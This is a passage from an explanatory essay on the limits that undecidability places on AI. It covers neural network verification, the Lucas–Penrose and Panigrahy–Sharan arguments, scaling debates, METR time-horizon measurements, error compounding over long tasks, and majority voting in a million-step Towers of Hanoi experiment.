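- If x is above 1, both are active, and y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

The property therefore holds for all x. Within each case the network is a weighted sum plus a constant, which is easy to analyse, but a network with k ReLUs can have up to 2^k cases. Good tools use quick range estimates to rule out most cases and split into separate cases only where necessary.

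In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a network can violate a simple property is *NP-complete*. If a method could always do this in polynomial time, every problem whose solutions are quick to check could also be solved in polynomial time, which most theorists believe is impossible. Katz and colleagues were still able to check properties of networks designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs and five numerical inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. They proved some properties for every input in the specified ranges, found violations of others, and could not settle a few within the time limit.

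Later tools have handled image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they usually prove a narrower property, that changing the pixels of one given image by less than a certain amount does not change the network's classification. Such a proof covers an enormous number of slightly altered images, but it does not apply to a different photograph. Many tools also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, so a proof about the software that runs must allow for rounding errors.

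*Transformers*, the type of network behind most language models, are harder still. Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange studied a version that reads a text and returns a yes-or-no verdict. For idealised transformers that accept texts of any length, no program can decide in general whether some text produces a "yes". They found that the problem becomes decidable under certain conditions when the transformer uses numbers of fixed precision. In some of these cases, solving it provably takes more than polynomial time, even if P and PSPACE are equal.

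Language models also lack specifications like those for the aircraft networks, because a requirement such as "gives no harmful advice" is not a condition on a few numbers. The software around a model is easier to specify. If a company lets a model prepare payments, engineers can prove that the surrounding program never sends one without a person's approval, whatever the model writes.

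## Whether people escape the limit

A human-level AI needs only the abilities that people have, so the theorems about deciders count against it only if people can do what no program can. No known method lets a person tell, for every program, whether it is correct, yet programmers write and check software that others rely on. Anyone who thinks premise 4 of the argument about AI holds for machines but not for people has to explain the difference.

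### Kurzweil's reply

In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) lists a version of this argument among the objections to his forecasts of human-level AI and calls it the "criticism from the Church-Turing thesis". As he summarizes it, critics argue that no computer can solve certain classes of problem, because no Turing machine can solve them and Turing machines can imitate every other computer. The critics claim that people can solve these problems, and conclude that machines will never have the full range of human intelligence.

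Kurzweil denies that people can. They make educated guesses and use methods that work in some cases, but a program can do the same, often faster. The Busy Beaver results fit this description, since people and programs settled those cases together and neither had a general method. (Kurzweil uses the Busy Beaver as his own example, but he calls the six-state value easy to determine, and it is still unknown.)

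Kurzweil (1992) gave an earlier version of the reply in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence, Part 2*, remarking that no human had ever solved one of Turing's unsolvable problems, or at least that no one had proved they had. Tests could not prove it either, because any record of a person's answers is finite and a program could give the same answers from a table.

Kurzweil also holds that people could never solve these problems, because the brain obeys physical laws that a program can simulate to any precision. This assumes that all the physics in the brain is computable, which is plausible but unproved. His reply works without this assumption, because the objection depends on people being able to decide halting, and there is no evidence that they can.

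Even the philosopher John Lucas, the best-known defender of the view that minds are not machines, accepts only that Turing's theorem suggests something no computer can do, not that people can do it (*Minds, Machines, and Gödel*, 1996). He bases his argument on Gödel's theorem instead.

### The Lucas–Penrose argument

Lucas published his argument in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose defended a version of it in two books, in 1989 and 1994. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasons roughly as follows:

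1. A machine that states truths of arithmetic has finitely many kinds of operation and finitely many starting assumptions. Everything it can state is therefore a theorem of some formal system S.
2. If S is consistent, it cannot prove a certain sentence G, which in effect states "S does not prove G".
3. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that G is true.
4. So for every such machine there is a truth that a person can state and the machine cannot.
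5. So no machine is a complete model of the human mind.

Adding the Gödel sentence G to the machine's axioms does not help, because the enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence. Lucas also considers a machine that keeps adding its own Gödel sentences. A finite rule generates these additions, so the resulting system has a Gödel sentence too.

Turing had already objected in 1950 that a person can outdo only one machine at a time in this way, never all machines at once. Lucas answers that one at a time is enough, because anyone who claims that the mind is a machine has to say which machine, and Lucas then needs only one truth that this machine cannot prove. Lucas is right that statement 5 follows from statement 4, but the weak point of his argument is statement 3.

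Penrose then concluded that consciousness arises from quantum processes, and that explaining it might take a revolution in physics. Current quantum mechanics would not be enough, since a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer. If people can do what no Turing machine can, the new physics would have to include something that no program can simulate.

### How the person knows that the system is consistent

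Gödel's proof establishes only that G is true if S is consistent, and for the usual systems S can prove this conditional too. But S cannot prove its own consistency, so a person who asserts G must have some other reason to believe that S is consistent. Lucas concedes that there is no absolute proof of this, and that one can only examine the machine and see whether it appears consistent.

Most mathematicians believe that the 748-state Turing machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF never halts, though ZF cannot prove this if ZF is consistent. They have a picture of what sets are like, and a century of work has turned up no contradiction. This is good evidence but not a proof, and similar confidence has been misplaced before. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the system from which Gottlob Frege had been deriving arithmetic. A program that took the consistency of ZF as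 an extra axiom would also report that the machine never halts, with about as much justification as the mathematicians have.

People have proved some weaker systems consistent, as Gerhard Gentzen did for elementary arithmetic in 1936. But his proof uses a principle that goes beyond the axioms of arithmetic, and a machine given that principle can find the same proof. If S already contains everything a person can prove, that person has no further principle with which to prove S consistent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas suggested that we may have to assume our own consistency to think at all. Even if he is right, the assumption could still be false.

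Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that writing down G requires detailed knowledge of S. A formal system that matched a human mind might be too complicated for any human to understand, in which case we could be machines that cannot find their own Gödel sentences. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help. They might well help write G down, but somebody would still have to know that S is consistent.

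In 1962, C. H. Whiteley applied Lucas's argument to Lucas himself, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, so if he is consistent, he cannot assert it. The sentence is therefore true, and everyone except Lucas can say so. By the reasoning of the five statements, Lucas would not be a complete model of the human mind either.

### Fallible people and fallible machines

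Gödel's theorem also does not apply to inconsistent systems, which in ordinary logic prove every sentence, including G. People contradict themselves fairly often. Lucas replies that these contradictions are mistakes, which people withdraw when they notice them, and that people do not go on to believe everything.

But a machine can also withdraw its mistakes. The logician Hartley Rogers proposed a machine that provisionally adopts unproved statements and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas answers that such a machine still follows rules, so one can construct a Gödel sentence for it as for any other. His argument is incomplete, because Gödel's theorem applies to systems whose theorems a program can list. A program may be unable to list the statements that a self-correcting machine never withdraws, since the machine may later withdraw a statement that it accepts now.

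In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, Turing said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (excerpted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). The halting theorem shows less than this, since it rules out only a machine that always answers and is never wrong. Turing's remark is better read as a warning against expecting an intelligent machine to be infallible, since people aren't infallible either.

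Turing returned to the subject in 1951, in a passage that *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) quotes. He accepts that any machine will sometimes fail to answer a question that a mathematician could answer. But he adds that mathematicians make mistakes, and that he thinks this danger unavoidably comes with their power to hit on an entirely new method.

Rapaport, an AI researcher, writes that most logicians think Lucas and Penrose are wrong, and that no proof that human thought is non-computable is as widely accepted as the halting theorem. He concludes that there is no known logical or mathematical reason why AI should not match people, though he does not claim that it certainly will.

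### A theorem about accurate and trusted systems

A result from 2026 revives part of Lucas's idea in a more careful form. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan consider AI systems that may abstain. They define three properties:

- A system is *accurate* if every answer it gives is correct.
- A group of people *trust* a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on a proof or on tests, and it may be mistaken.
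- A system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance above zero of solving it too.

The theorem is that no system can have all three. One of the tasks in the proof is to tell whether a program finishes on every input. Let A be the system, and suppose for now that A always finishes and makes no random choices. Then consider this program:

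```
BLIND_SPOT():
    if A, given the text of BLIND_SPOT, answers "always finishes":
        loop for ever
    else:
        return 0
```

If A answered "always finishes", BLIND_SPOT would loop for ever and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore does not give that answer, so BLIND_SPOT returns 0 and finishes. The answer "does not always finish" would also be wrong, so A has to abstain. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow this reasoning and correctly conclude that BLIND_SPOT always finishes.

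In this simple case the person does not need to trust A, because they could run BLIND_SPOT and watch it finish. Trust matters in the full proof, which also covers systems that make random choices or sometimes run forever. That proof's program takes two inputs, a program p and a record of a run of A. If the record is genuine and ends with A certifying that p always finishes, the program runs p on those same two inputs and returns an altered version of the result. Otherwise it returns 0.

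Nobody can find out whether this program always finishes by running it, because it has infinitely many possible inputs. But if A certifies only programs that always finish, then this one always finishes too, so people who trust A have a short proof that it does. An accurate A can never certify it. If A did, someone could give the program its own text and the record of the run in which A certified it, and the program would have to return something different from what it returns, which is impossible.

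### How much depends on trust

The people in this theorem have an extra premise, that A is accurate, but they do not reason better than A. A program could also prove that if A is accurate, the constructed program always finishes. If people trust an inaccurate system, the same reasoning can lead them to a false answer. A "provably correct solution" in the paper's sense can therefore depend on an assumption that nobody has proved.

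Oddly, this means that a system can lose human-level reasoning without being changed. Suppose that an accurate system has human-level reasoning while nobody trusts it. If a user then reads some test results and begins to assume that it is accurate, that user can solve a problem that the system cannot, so the system no longer has human-level reasoning.

A system that proves its answers cannot simply take the missing premise, its own accuracy, as an axiom, because by Löb's theorem it would then prove every statement, including false ones. Its developers can instead build a successor that gives the right answer about the first system's blind spot. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that the successor has its own blind spot, just as a patched HALT has a new OPPOSITE.

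A person can face a similar problem. A program could ask a mathematician, Anna, whether it will finish, then loop forever if she answers "yes" within an hour and stop otherwise. Everyone who trusts Anna never to give a wrong answer knows that the program will stop, but Anna can't tell it so without being wrong. The parallel isn't exact, because Anna can still give a colleague the right answer, while A has only one official answer. But it suggests that the difficulty comes from being asked a question that depends on one's own answer, not from being a machine.

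The definition of human-level reasoning is also stricter than the name implies. It requires a system to have some chance of solving every problem for which any human has a proof, which no individual person can do. Panigrahy and Sharan say that their result is more restricted than what Lucas and Penrose claimed, and that they are not arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior.

The paper extends the theorem in two ways that matter for scale and error. One adds a time limit and is similar to the program CONTRARY. For any limit of T steps, there is a program that people who trust A can quickly show does not halt within T steps, but A must abstain if it can run for only slightly fewer than T steps. With more computing time, A could run that program and see that it does not halt within T steps, but the same problem would recur with a larger T.

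The other extension relaxes the accuracy requirement, so the system's probability of answering "halts" only has to be within 25 percentage points of the true probability that the program halts, and likewise for "does not halt". Any such system that always finishes still abstains on some program that can be proved to halt with at least 99% probability.

These results concern the worst case, and Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The difficult programs in their proofs refer to the system under test. They cautiously suggest that such programs may become less far-fetched as AI systems become more general. Software that calls a language model is already common, but software that asks the model to predict the software's own behavior and then does the opposite has little use outside an attack. A system that is wrong as rarely as a careful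 expert is not accurate in the paper's sense, so the main theorem does not prevent it from reaching human level.

### Whether engineers would have to model the brain

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue for a gap between people and machines without using undecidability. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, summarises and criticises the argument in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Landgrebe and Smith hold that engineers could reach human-level intelligence only by emulating the human brain in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. But the brain is a *complex system*. Its behaviour depends on more than its last one or two steps, and averaging over space and time loses information about it. They maintain that no model can predict a complex system well enough for engineering,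 and they count fluid turbulence among the simplest examples of such systems.

Landgrebe and Smith call this a mathematical impossibility and compare it to the halting problem. Rapaport objects that they have no comparable proof. The halting theorem rules out every method, known or unknown, whereas Landgrebe and Smith show at most that the known methods fail. They reply that a suitable new kind of mathematics will never come, but the opinions they cite, from the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, don't prove this.

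Building an AI also probably does not require emulating the brain. Rapaport points out that an AI only has to achieve similar results, by whatever method. A balloonist can fly without calculating the motion of every atom of gas in the balloon. Developers trained today's language models on text and other data, without a predictive model of anyone's brain. Landgrebe and Smith thought it impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network that responds appropriately to any conversation taken as a whole. Rapaport, writing in July 2023, thought ChatGPT arguably did this already, though he did not think it understood what it wrote.

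Another argument in the book is that even an approximate model must fail, because its results deviate exponentially from reality. This is a serious problem for predicting what a particular person will say next month. For the same reason, we cannot use a weather model to predict whether it will rain in one town on a given day a month from now. But the model can still produce realistic weather. Likewise, an AI has to perform within the range of human ability, but does not have to copy any one human.

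Landgrebe and Smith add that an AI would have to act in a world full of complex systems. People do too, and Rapaport notes that they manage with incomplete models of the world. Brian Cantwell Smith had argued that all thinking and computation must rely on such models. For self-driving cars, Landgrebe and Smith ask for "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof", but human drivers have never offered that. Rapaport would instead ask whether self-driving cars have fewer serious accidents in total than people do, even if they have some kinds of accident that people never have.

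## What the limit implies for forecasts of reliable general AI

People were arguing about whether faster hardware would bring reliable software long before language models existed. In *One Half a Manifesto*, published by the website Edge in 2000, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier complained that researchers trusted Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, when they should have been learning to write better programs. Processing power grows, he wrote, but "so do the problems that processors have to solve". His new laptop was faster in every respect than the one he had used ten years earlier, but indexing its files for searching took all night instead of an hour.

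Lanier's reasons included that doubling the data usually more than doubles the work, and that hard disks had grown faster than the connections that carry data to and from them, which created bottlenecks. Large programs also accumulate old code written for other purposes, and the pieces fit together badly. He called software *brittle* because a small fault tends to stop a program altogether instead of making its results slightly worse. These are problems of engineering and computing resources, and none involves undecidability.

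In *One Half of an Argument* (2001), Kurzweil replied that complex software need not be brittle. Programs that land airliners and monitor patients in intensive care seldom fail, and he knew of no crash that automatic landing software had caused. He also estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while computing power per dollar doubled about every year. At those rates, computing power per dollar grows 4,096-fold in twelve years and programmers' productivity grows fourfold. Kurzweil accepted that hardware alone would not produce intelligent machines. He expected the missing software to come from studying the brain and from methods such as neural networks, which can develop complex behaviour without a programmer specifying each rule.

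Kurzweil answered a similar objection, which he called the "criticism from failure rates", in *The Singularity Is Near*. The biologist Thomas Ray had written that the most complex machines were failing alarmingly often, and he doubted that anyone could manage software with hundreds of millions of lines of code. Kurzweil thought such failures were rare and more often the fault of people than of computers. He added that every complex process is imperfect, including human intelligence.

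The landing software shows that complex programs can be reliable, but engineers achieved this by limiting what the software does and then testing it heavily or, as with the A340's flight controls, proving that whole classes of error cannot occur. Kurzweil's best examples are therefore better evidence for careful engineering than for scale.

### Arguments for and against scale today

The case for scale now relies on measurements. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as the model, its training data and its training compute grow. Some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. Two years later Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

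The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes both in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) and argues that scaling of this kind has failed. He says that predicting words better is not the same as understanding them, and that the curves are only observations and may not continue. One of his examples is Grok 3, which took 15 times as much computing as Grok 2 and still sometimes got basic mathematics and spelling wrong. In *Breaking news*, he explains that the underlying reason is that neural networks have trouble with cases outside the range of their training examples. No data set covers every unusual case, so he concludes that language models "will never be reliable".

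By scaling, Marcus means more data and more chips for training. He treats the extra time that newer models spend reasoning about each answer as a separate development. He expects it to help most in mathematics and programming, where developers can produce large amounts of verified training data. But this extra time is also a form of scale, so the improvements it brings weaken the general claim that scale cannot help, even if Marcus's narrower claim is right.

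Others object to the cost of reducing errors with more computing. The philosopher Toby Ord told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that each halving of the remaining error takes a million times as much computing. If the error is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computing, halving it means multiplying C by 2^20, or 1,048,576. That exponent is roughly the one OpenAI's researchers found. Under this formula the error can always fall further, but each halving soon costs more than anyone can pay. Models' success on useful tasks can improve much faster than this error falls, partly because developers also train them by rewarding correct solutions.

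None of these arguments relies on undecidability. Marcus argues from data and generalisation, and Ord from cost. Others, such as Alfonseca and colleagues in their work on containment, do use undecidability to prove that no system is right in every case, but they do not estimate how often a system will be wrong.

### What undecidability predicts about progress

The halting theorem implies that no AI system, however much computing power it has, will correctly answer every halting question about arbitrary programs. The theorem is compatible with a success rate that levels off at 60% as computing power grows, and with one that passes 99.9999%. Theorists have proved some lower limits on the failure rate, but these are far too small to matter here.

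The theorem also cannot explain why one system is more reliable than another, since it applies equally to all of them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, summarises a model's ability by its *50% time horizon*. This is how long skilled people need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. On METR's original set of tasks, the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

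### How errors add up over long tasks

Small error rates are a more immediate obstacle than undecidability. A system that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. To raise that chance to 99%, it could make only about one mistake per 100,000 steps. These figures assume that mistakes are independent and that any mistake ruins the task. If the system notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its chance of success rises from 37% to about 90%.

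Whether systems recover like this depends on the model. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments in which models that answered without first reasoning were more likely to get a step wrong after earlier mistakes. Qwen3, with its reasoning mode on, stayed fairly accurate up to the hundredth turn. But asking a model to reconsider can turn right answers into wrong ones.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord applied similar arithmetic to METR's results. He proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of success on a task of length t is then

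S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the 50% horizon. Like the half-life of a radioactive substance, T is the time in which the chance of success halves. The 80% horizon is T × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322 T, which is slightly less than a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is about a seventieth, and each further nine divides the horizon by about ten. If horizons double every seven months, the rate METR first reported, each further nine takes almost two years. With a doubling time of four months, it takes about 13 months.

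The prediction worked fairly well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR first put its 50% and 80% horizons at 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of a quarter. Revised figures from March 2026 were 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of a little over a third. For Claude Opus 4.5, however, the 80% horizon on the original tasks was only 27 minutes, less than a tenth of the 50% horizon. With a constant failure rate, it would have been 93 minutes. METR (2026) estimated that the model's 50% horizon was 11% longer on a newer set of tasks, and later lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, but neither change is large enough to account for the difference.

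### What the gap between the horizons means

In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had used a curve with one more parameter, k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. For a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the two curves give very different results at high levels of reliability:

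| Required success rate | Longest task if k = 1 | Longest task if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 15 seconds |
| 99.9% | 25 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

The lower rows are extrapolations. Ord points out that METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than the curve with k and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. He calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

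If the failure rate fell during a task, an agent that survived the early part of a very long task would probably finish it. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, but half the tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the rest have one of 10 hours. The 50% horizon for the whole set is then about 44 minutes, and the 80% horizon is about 7 minutes, or about one sixth as long.

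Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no curve of the kinds in use can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Repeated attempts give more information. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a similar two-hour task. If most of the risk comes at the start, two successes are less likely, because the agent must get through the risky part twice.

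Zhao found no clear sign of a falling rate for any model in METR's data. For the five leading models in the older data, the results pointed to a rising rate. This could be because mistakes build up during a task or because the difficulty for AI grows faster than the time people need, but the data don't show which. The analysis also relies on assumptions that can't be checked with these data, such as the same mix of easy and hard tasks at every length.

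Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In the 2 to 30 minute range, a slight change in a model's success rate moves its 80% horizon a long way, so the 27-minute estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 may be imprecise. The overall trend is more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler calculated that errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

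### Measurements from 2026

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Marcus's expectation that progress would be fastest where a program can check the answers.

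*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures reliability separately from accuracy. In its results, larger models were generally better at judging when they were likely to be right and at coping with changes to their task, but they were often less consistent from one run to the next. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable than others, though their reliability had improved less than their accuracy.

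Results from everyday work are less encouraging than benchmark results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam finds from data on internal use at OpenAI and Google that AI handles much shorter tasks there than METR's figures suggest. At OpenAI, the 80% horizon on such work also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

Zvi Mowshowitz is more impressed by the speed of progress. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses METR's estimate, from a study of Anthropic, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). Naam and Mowshowitz disagree about the future, but their data are compatible, because a system can improve quickly and still be unreliable on long, untidy tasks.

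### A million steps without an error

Repetition can make up for unreliable steps under the right conditions. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete them all without an error about once in 10^456 attempts.

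Their system, MAKER, asks a language model for a single move at a time. Each request contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system then holds a vote:

```
NEXT_MOVE(position, previous move, k):
    repeat:
        ask the model for the next move and the new position
        if the answer is too long or badly formatted:
            discard it
        else:
            count one vote for it
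        if one answer leads every other by k votes:
            return that answer
```

Suppose that each vote is right with probability p and, in the worst case, that all the wrong votes agree with one another. The right answer then wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

For p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, which gives a 99.9% chance of solving the whole puzzle. The necessary lead k grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, with k = 3, and the system made every move correctly. Voting is a form of scale, since it uses the same model more often. Here it turned near-certain failure into success, although it does not create a decider.

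The method needed steps whose answers were easy to compare. The strategy in the prompt left only one correct move at each step, so the system could match answers symbol by symbol. Meyerson and colleagues also knew the right answers, which let them measure the error rate on a sample of steps and choose k before the full run. Two correct essays or programs seldom match word for word, so voting on them requires another way to tell whether they agree.

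Errors also had to be largely independent. If the model is wrong 60% of the time on a particular move, a vote with k = 3 gives the wrong answer 77% of the time, and one such move in a million can ruin the run. In a trial with two answers for each of 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. But in the full run, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding badly formatted answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

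Such independence seems to be rarer on ordinary tasks. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of cases, a model either succeeded on every run of a METR task or failed on every run. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Voting does not help with tasks the model fails every time.

A short program can also solve the puzzle:

```
HANOI(n, start, goal, spare):
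    if n > 0:
        HANOI(n − 1, start, spare, goal)
        move disk n from start to goal
        HANOI(n − 1, spare, goal, start)
```

One can prove the recursive Tower of Hanoi program correct for any number of disks, because if it works for n − 1 disks, it works for n. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a program could solve the puzzle, but wanted to test whether language models can carry out a very long series of instructions. They largely leave the harder problems of finding a strategy and dividing up an unfamiliar task to future work. When a task has a specification this exact, it may be cheaper to have a model write the program and its proof than to have it carry out every step.

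### Evidence that should change a forecast

Proving that another class of questions about AI is undecidable should hardly change anyone's forecast of reliability, because many such classes are already known. Error rates on tasks unlike those in the training data matter much more. If Marcus is right, these will stay high. Researchers can test this with problems written after a model's training has ended, especially in subjects where no program can score the answers. The case against scale will be much weaker if errors in those subjects fall as fast as they have in programming, but Marcus will have been largely right if errors fall only where developers can generate verified answers in bulk.

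Claims of very high reliability need direct measurement because the curves diverge so much above 80%. After n independent runs without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A claim of 99% reliability therefore requires about 300 successes in a row, and a claim of 99.9% requires about 3,000. The runs must also resemble the work the system will do. It would be encouraging if 80% horizons caught up with 50% horizons. It would also help if a model's errors on repeated runs became more independent, because voting would then correct more of them.

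The share of shipped code with machine-checked proofs is also worth tracking. AI systems can already write such proofs for many small programs. If such proofs became routine for the software people depend on, the error rate of the model that wrote the code would matter less, because the proof checker would reject its faulty proofs. The count should include only code whose specification someone has examined for gaps.
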